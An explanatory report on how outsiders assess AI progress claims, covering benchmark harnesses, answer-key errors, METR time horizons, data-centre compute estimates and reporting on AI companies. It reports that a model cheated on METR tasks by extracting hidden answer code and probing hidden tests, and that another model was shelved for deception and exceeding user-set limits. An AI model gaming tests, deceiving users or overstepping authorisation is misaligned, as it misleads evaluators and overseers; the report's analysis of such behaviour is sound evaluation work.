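Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than it ever did in the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize now reports both results. The Standard harness gives all developers the same minimal conditions, so its scores are better for comparing their models. The adapter's scores are a better guide to how well Astra could perform for customers, because they can use the same features.

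OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". News reports compared that with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admitted that the site's own launch coverage had made this comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

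The comparison with humans needs the same care. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be right, because the average player may not solve every game efficiently even if people can solve them all.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Even in a good harness, a model can fail because the test is wrong. Epoch AI's FrontierMath contains several hundred mathematics problems, almost all unpublished. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and a program checks the final answer. According to a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems and found that the true share was higher.

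Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the FrontierMath benchmark's problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correcting or removing. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that earlier human checks had suggested about one problem in 20 was faulty. It also reports that the corrections raised all models' scores but left their ranking mostly unchanged.

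The correction therefore matters more for trends than for rankings. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 before the correction, and OpenAI announced 98% for Astra after it. Some of that gap must come from the repaired problems, because a model could hardly have reached 98% legitimately on a test with so many faulty ones.

Coding benchmarks have a similar weakness. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project, then runs tests on the code it writes. If the tests check for something the bug report doesn't mention, a good solution can fail. OpenAI paid software developers to screen out bad tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which it released in 2024. That screening was evidently not enough, because OpenAI later audited the benchmark for remaining faults, along with a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

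### What counts as a success

A test can also be sound and still leave the evaluator unsure how to score an attempt. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

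| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR excluded the cheating attempts, and so had no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring strong models.

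METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring how much useful work the model does, but it may understate what Sol could have done if it had attempted the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate Sol's ability, because finding a flaw in a test can be much easier than doing the task. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models based partly on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion didn't really come from METR's own best-known measure.

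### When the calculation changes

METR had already revised its horizons in March 2026, after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its formula included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, so the mistake had made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

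In the same month, METR published an analysis of other choices it could reasonably have made differently. About 15% of its tasks are public, and leaving those out cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks.

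The shape of the fitted curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. The standard formula assumes that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but models sometimes do. These failures make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, as one would expect from better results.

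The human times are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual attempts by its testers were within about a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Most reasonable alternatives stayed within the published error bars. In January, one of the original paper's main authors had already written in a note for METR that many people overstated the precision of the measurements.

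### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None took longer than 30 hours. In February, METR called the enlarged set "nearly saturated", and in May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

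*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The new task set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for the length of tasks models can finish. At that rate, task length would grow tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

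Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but it is harder to check how long those tasks take people. METR can ask a professional to spend an afternoon on a task, but few will spend a month on one, so METR has to estimate more of the task lengths.

The update also covers work that a program can't easily score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results deserve as much attention as the working-week figure, because a large part of AI research is choosing what to research and judging whether it worked.

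Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle internally at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

These are again the companies' own figures, and staff may give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. Even so, METR's own research supports part of his argument. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program ran tests on it. A time horizon is best read as a measure of progress on tidy, checkable tasks, and nobody yet knows how much of that progress carries over to other work.

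Epoch has tried to avoid the ceiling by using problems that nobody had solved. For a new benchmark, the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected 68 conjectures posed or studied by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The benchmark therefore doesn't need an answer key, which could be wrong or leak to a developer. The main remaining risk is that the Lean version of a conjecture doesn't match the original. Bloom reviewed the versions that Epoch had translated by machine.

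Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported that Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, including many in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A low score under Epoch's budget is therefore a poor guide to what a developer can do with its own systems and more money.

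### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch has relied mainly on philanthropic grants, especially from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It also takes commissions, and one damaged its reputation long before anyone found the errors in FrontierMath.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch approached several possible funders for the benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which it would own. Epoch could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked for permission before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024 but didn't receive it in time, so the announcement didn't mention OpenAI. The agreement allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of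 them didn't know.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, Fortune (2025) reported. By then Epoch had OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's funding for the benchmark, and did so. But Epoch didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions, so readers still couldn't judge how far to trust the score.

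The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had been left uninformed. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He pointed to a set of problems OpenAI hadn't seen that Epoch could use to check the company's results. But Epoch was still finalising that set and, by its own account, would give OpenAI the problems without the solutions. According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

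OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to develop o3. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one commenter thought a legally binding promise would be worth more than an informal one, because a whistleblower could expose a breach.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. The December figure of 25% could still be accurate, because the released model was different from the one in the announcement, and the two tests used different settings and selections of problems. But people who had expected customers to get the model that scored 25% were disappointed.

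Later runs allowed a more direct check of whether OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions it held. If it had, the models should do better on those problems than on the ones Epoch had held back. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found the opposite for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 50% of the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% on Tier 4 for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the easier tiers the gap reversed, with 52% on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant.

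These results make large-scale cheating unlikely, but they can't rule out a small advantage. Tier 4 then had only 48 private problems, and the ones Epoch held back may have been easier. A better test would compare OpenAI's models with its rivals' models on both the problems OpenAI could see and the ones held back. If OpenAI's models did better relative to rivals on the problems it could see, their difficulty couldn't explain the difference.

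Epoch promised in January 2025 to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public from the start. Its public disclosure has clearly improved. Its reports on GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all state how many Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see, and the benchmark's web page has a notice about the funding. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether contributors now get this information in time. OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of FrontierMath after the June 2026 correction. The Erdős problems avoid the problem of exclusive access because everyone can read them and nobody had the solutions when Epoch chose them.

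### Who finds the mistakes

METR corrected its own curves and Epoch its own benchmark problems, while OpenAI audited the coding benchmarks and showed how ARC Prize's harness affected scores. A monitor's figures can therefore be wrong. A developer's complaint about them may be justified, because developers know their models well and can afford to investigate a surprising score.

Developers have good reason to investigate errors that lower their models' scores, such as a harness that deletes a model's reasoning or a test that rejects correct code, but they may not look for errors that raise them. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons. It is worth rerunning a test when a developer disputes a low score, but someone other than the developer needs to check the high scores it celebrates for cheating,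 leaked answers and a favourable harness.

Outsiders can check these measurements only if they can see enough of the underlying material. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so anyone can repeat the calculation with a different curve. But most of its tasks are private, as are nearly all the FrontierMath problems, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. That secrecy also limits who can spot a bad question. Errors remained in FrontierMath for 19 months after the benchmark was announced, while Epoch needed OpenAI's written agreement to share the problems with other parties.

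## Estimating computing power from outside

Outsiders can test a model only when they have access to it, but they can estimate a developer's computing power much sooner, sometimes when the site for a data centre has only been cleared. These estimates are useful because the best models have generally needed more training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) than the models before them.

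Computing power on this scale is also expensive to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres assumes a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (power for the computing equipment, excluding cooling and lighting). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 0.8 gigawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

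Outsiders have to estimate computing power because developers now publish much less. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute in 2023, and such secrecy is now normal for closed models. Meta, by contrast, disclosed that it trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

### Two ways to calculate training compute

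The first method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training calculations. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break down. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

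100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶

That is about three times the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. An outsider may know the number of chips fairly well but usually has to guess the utilisation and the running time.

| Utilisation | Running time | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 20% | 90 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 45 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
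| 20% | 45 days | 0.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% | 135 days | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |

If both guesses could be off by 50% in either direction, the highest estimate is nine times the lowest, and the lowest is below the legal threshold.

Manufacturers publish peak speed, one of the four inputs, but it is easy to copy the wrong figure. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. Epoch AI halves it because, as far as it knows, developers don't use the shortcut to train frontier models. With 16-bit numbers, the speed halves again, to roughly the 10¹⁵ in the example. The same 100,000 chips could therefore appear to have done 3, 6 or 12 × 10²⁶ operations, depending on the figure used.

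The second method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about the same as in the first example.

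This method avoids guesses about utilisation and running time, but developers of closed models rarely publish either of the inputs it needs. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. The formula also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at tasks and learns from the results.

### How outsiders track data centres

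Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Smaller sites are the hardest to find, and together they could hold a lot of computing capacity.

The search for a data centre often begins with a news story. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch looked through satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site it already knew in Indiana. From above, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse mainly in the equipment around it: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and, nearly always, a substation.

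The cooling units are the most useful of these, because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch identifies the type of unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove, using specifications for hundreds of cooling products. It calculates the IT power by dividing the total by a factor that allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, then works out how many chips that power could run. If it doesn't know which chips are inside, it infers them from what the owner was buying at the time. It converts the chip count into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

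Permits give outsiders some idea of a company's plans before it builds anything. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the documents state how many there will be and how powerful they are. Their total capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's full power demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have backup power for much less than their full demand. Some local governments don't put permits online.

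Suppliers are another source. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* (2025) tracked the gas turbines that Elon Musk's company xAI was renting from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company, for its data centres in Memphis. xAI accounted for 1,140 megawatts (MW) of Solaris' order book. SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model to companies. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch has published its method without explaining in detail how to analyse the satellite images.

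### Where the figure for Colossus 2 comes from

Colossus 2, the newer of the Memphis sites, was the largest data centre in Epoch's database in September 2026, at about 946 MW of IT power. Epoch says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that would mean a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW.

The 946 MW is only partly an outside estimate. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, described the site in the documents it filed before going public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) quotes those documents as saying that the first cluster of chips uses about 210 MW, the second uses 220 MW, and the next expansion would add over 400 MW. Epoch multiplied the total of 830 MW by 1.14, its standard allowance for other computing equipment, to get 946 MW. Its own contribution was to judge from the images that SpaceX had completed the expansion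 by mid-June. Epoch also calculated about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines, which supports the company's figures but suggests a slightly smaller site.

By November, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had reached about 1,037 MW and overtaken Colossus 2. The order could easily be wrong, because the gap is small and the estimates have large errors. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. New Carlisle also leads only in power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates that it has 818,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1,112,000 at Colossus 2, whose chips do more calculations per watt.

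### Checking the estimates

In January 2026, Musk presented Colossus 2 as the first AI data centre to run at a gigawatt, with 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch counted the site's cooling equipment and found only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, too little to run that many chips at full power even in winter, as 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reported. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May.

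SpaceX's *S-1/A* later supported Epoch. It lists the combined power draw of the chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 as 1.0 gigawatt on 31 March, more than two months after Musk's announcement. Epoch's forecast for May also held up reasonably well. Its estimate for mid-June was 946 MW of IT power, and cooling and other overheads would take the site's total demand past a gigawatt.

The filing also provides a rougher check on the size of Epoch's estimates. For early April, Epoch puts Colossus 2 at 490 MW and Colossus 1 at 340 MW. The total of 830 MW is 17% below SpaceX's figure of 1 GW. Some of the gap may come from chips that were installed but not yet running, which SpaceX's figure includes. The two figures aren't fully independent, because Epoch now uses the filing for its Colossus 2 estimate.

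Epoch's best result was for a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. It counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two large fans, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit document converts to about 212 MW. In the other cases where Epoch had a reference value, such as one based on a known number of chips, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch had adjusted the model using those same cases, so it will probably do worse on new sites, and the factor of 1.4 is a safer guide to its accuracy there.

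Some errors were much larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated that one building used 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch noticed the mistake because the building was far too small to use that much power, but a similar mistake with a more plausible result could have gone unnoticed. The model doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

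Epoch can also estimate a site's power correctly but misidentify its chips. On 1 November 2026, it raised its estimate for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China, to 97,000 H100-equivalents. Five days later, it cut the estimate to 53,000 because it had decided that most of the chips were different, generally weaker models. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

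Satellite images do not reliably show who is using a data centre. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which had belonged to one of its competitors. The companies announced the deal themselves, while Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* found no major changes at the site between February and mid-June, apart from some solar panels next to it.

Colossus 2 has several users at once. According to a passage in SpaceX's filing highlighted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), the company was training its Grok 5 model there while also renting capacity to Anthropic. Counting the fans on the roof would not show how the capacity is divided. The division can also change quickly, because either party can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

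For this reason, Epoch also estimates how much computing power each developer can use across all sites, including what it rents. The evidence is mostly financial and corporate and varies a lot in quality.

| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Estimates of Google's chips and of DeepMind's share |
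| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Estimates of Meta's chips and of the lab's share |

The intervals overlap so much that the order is uncertain. Google and Meta also use AI chips for other purposes, such as recommending posts and advertisements, and neither says how many its AI lab gets. Epoch AI calls its own estimate of the Meta lab's share "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

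OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because Epoch could also calculate it from the company's reported spending on cloud computing. That gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, only 6% less. For the end of 2024, though, the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method 384,000. The evidence on Anthropic conflicts more. In its memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain part of the difference. OpenAI could also have been wrong about Anthropic's capacity.

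Even an exact count of a developer's chips wouldn't show how many of them train models. Developers also need chips to answer customers' questions, and they can switch at least some of them between the two jobs. Epoch estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power went to research and development in 2025, the equivalent of some 900,000 H100s. But that half includes failed experiments and small trial runs as well as training the models OpenAI released.

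Outsiders also can't see improvements in method. If a company learns to train an equally good model with half the operations, its data centres look the same as before. An outsider who judged companies only by their chips would underestimate this company's progress and overestimate the progress of one that used its chips badly.

### Closed models of 2026

Epoch's work on data centres and developers' chips includes no estimate of the computing power used to train GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Such estimates are hard to make because outsiders don't know how many chips each training run used or for how long.

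Even for Grok 5, where SpaceX named the site and disclosed the chips, outsiders can only roughly estimate the computing power used. In the spring of 2026, Colossus 2 had about 556,000 H100-equivalents. If Grok 5 was trained on all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, using 8-bit numbers, the total would be about 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations. If it was trained on a tenth of them, the total would be 3.4 × 10²⁶. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer, and the 90 days and the 40% are also guesses. Anyone who quotes a precise figure for a closed model should therefore be able to name either a source inside the company or the number of chips, running time and utilisation used in the calculation.

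## Journalists, leaks and people inside the companies

Reporters are the outsiders most likely to have a source inside a company. Much of what the public knows about unreleased models, developers' finances and arguments among their staff first appeared in news stories, many of which cite unnamed sources.

### Who talks to reporters

| Source | What the source tends to know | What the source tends to want |
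|---|---|---|
| Leaked or published documents | Exact wording and figures on one date | Depends on who passed them on, and why they chose those pages |
| Named staff and spokespeople | The company's decision and its official reasons | A good impression of the company |
| Unnamed staff | Their own team's work, and second-hand accounts of other teams | To warn the public, win an internal argument or settle a score |
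| Investors | Figures from fundraising presentations | A high valuation for a company they own, a low one for a company they hope to buy into |
| Parties to a lawsuit | Internal emails and sworn testimony, often years old | To win the case |

Documents are more reliable than memory for exact wording and amounts, but readers still need to know what the figures cover. In September 2026, Reuters saw the prospectus that Anthropic had prepared for its sale of shares to the public. *Scoop*, an Axios story (Mills, 2026), reports that Anthropic gave its 2025 revenue in the prospectus as nearly $4.6 billion. The story also puts the company's annualised revenue in July 2026 at about $65 billion. Both figures can be right, because the first is money earned over a year, while the second is a run rate, which scales up a short recent period to a full year.

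Lawsuits produce evidence that no company would volunteer, though usually late. In October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified in Elon Musk's case against the company about the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman almost two years earlier. He confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and conceded that he had taken much of it from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, without checking it with the other people involved. Even a senior insider like Sutskever, who was a co-founder and sat on the board, can be repeating what a colleague said.

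Reporters usually describe unnamed sources as "people familiar with the matter", which could mean an engineer who ran a test or a banker who saw one slide. Careful reporters are more specific. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*, by Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo in The Information in late 2023, attributed the revenue figure to two people with knowledge of it and explained that it was the previous month's revenue multiplied by 12. With that detail, readers at least know what a later figure would have to match.

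Readers can better judge a claim from an unnamed source by asking how many people the reporter spoke to, whether those people had firsthand knowledge, whether the reporter saw a document, and exactly what the company denied. If two people saw the same slide, their accounts have a single origin. A company's refusal to comment reveals almost nothing, since many companies decline whether a story is true or false.

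Journalists can break some stories using public information. In April 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had been in charge of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks, wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team at the company. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that he had left the risk role weeks earlier without a company announcement. A spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had reorganised its safety governance. The reporter recognised why the post mattered and got the company to answer.

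Some stories come from the company itself. OpenAI told Axios first that it was delaying GPT-6 Astra because of the model's cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. A story like this is usually accurate about the decision, because the company made it. But the company also chooses the day, the reporter and the first explanation the public hears. Axios added context of its own, including that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause.

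### Two scoops in one week

On 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had already spoken to the Journal on the record for its story, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

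The confirmation covers the decision and OpenAI's reasons for it, but not the underlying test results, which are still self-reported. Outlets also differed in how bad they made the results sound. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted a statement in which Jain said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. Ray reported that Jain had described what OpenAI viewed as high levels of deception, which the CBS story did not mention. Jain also said the model gave up on difficult tasks less often than earlier ones, but that the same persistence could lead it to exceed the limits a user had set.

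The revenue story, published a day later, was much less accurate. Citing "sources familiar with the financials", Mills reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown more than 70% since the start of July and was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills put the figure at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, and named Axios among the outlets that had published the higher figure.

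A difference in accounting explained the discrepancy. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. According to Mills, the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

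Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* adds a second explanation that doesn't fit easily with the first. On this account, investors took August's figure of $40 billion and added the 70% growth that OpenAI had told them about:

40 × 1.7 = 68

The result is close to "almost $70 billion", so this is plausible. But if the 70% covered growth since the start of July, the calculation counts July's growth twice, because the August figure already included it.

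A reader could have noticed the problem on 29 September. If revenue had grown 70% since the start of July to reach $70 billion, it must have started at about $41 billion. But in August, OpenAI's run rate had only recently passed $40 billion, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it had risen more than 20% in July alone, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. That suggests a starting point of about $33 billion, which would grow to only $57 billion after a 70% increase. The figures are rounded, so the mismatch couldn't prove the report wrong, but it was a good reason to ask what the $70 billion included.

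OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the lower figure either. Inc. Russia (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had given investors a figure of about $50 billion for the end of September and expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment. It was then discussing a new funding round of $30 billion or more, so both the company and its existing investors had reason to favor a high figure. Some outlets corrected the figure but kept the comparison with Anthropic that had caused the problem. Business Today wrote that OpenAI, at $50 billion, now trailed Anthropic, at $65 billion, although the two companies still count partner sales differently.

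### The Q* reports

An accurate leak about a project can still mislead people about its significance. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The story linked the letter to a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters hadn't seen the letter and said it couldn't verify the researchers' claims about what Q* could do.

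Many readers and some outlets took this to mean that OpenAI had come close to AGI and that the board had fired Altman over it. The same day, The Verge cited a person who said that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. That person was anonymous, as were the two sources they contradicted. The larger claim kept circulating, and five months later Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* still listed it among the leaks from the failed coup.

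The project was real. Altman came close to confirming it that month when he called the news an "unfortunate leak" in an interview. In July 2024, Reuters reported that Q* had become a project named Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Reasoning models were a major advance, so the researchers were right to think they had something important.

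Later accounts do not support the link to the firing. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, but Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave a compatible account, saying that he had withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company. Sutskever's testimony also concerned Altman's honesty. Nobody has published the letter.

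### OpenAI's exit agreements

Six months later, on 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper published a story in Vox based on much better evidence. She reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that for many was worth far more than their salary. One of Piper's examples was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who had left without signing and expected to give up his equity.

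Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He admitted the exit documents had contained a provision about doing so, and said he was embarrassed that he hadn't known. His first claim could be true without contradicting Piper, because a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

In her second story, on 22 May, Piper checked the rest of his reply against documents. She had obtained the founding papers of the company that held employees' equity. The papers gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel that equity or stop people from selling it, and they bore Altman's signature, dated April 2023. The signature made his claim of ignorance much harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause. Piper also had exit papers that gave departing employees only days to decide.

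Within a day of that story, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, and said it would remove the clause from its standard paperwork. In June, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking developers to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. In July, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. The story therefore made it easier for other people to become sources.

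It also shows why, before May 2024, a lack of complaints from former staff was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025, two campaign groups, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*. Most of the material was already public, although the title suggests a leak. The groups collected news stories, legal documents, company statements and remarks by former staff, and arranged them by topic, including the company's restructuring, Altman's integrity, and safety.

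A compilation mainly saves readers time. Articles about OpenAI's governance had come out over several years in many publications, some behind paywalls. With the dates and links in one place, a reader can make comparisons that a single article rarely has room for, such as between a promise and a later decision, or between Altman's statement about the exit agreements and the papers he had signed.

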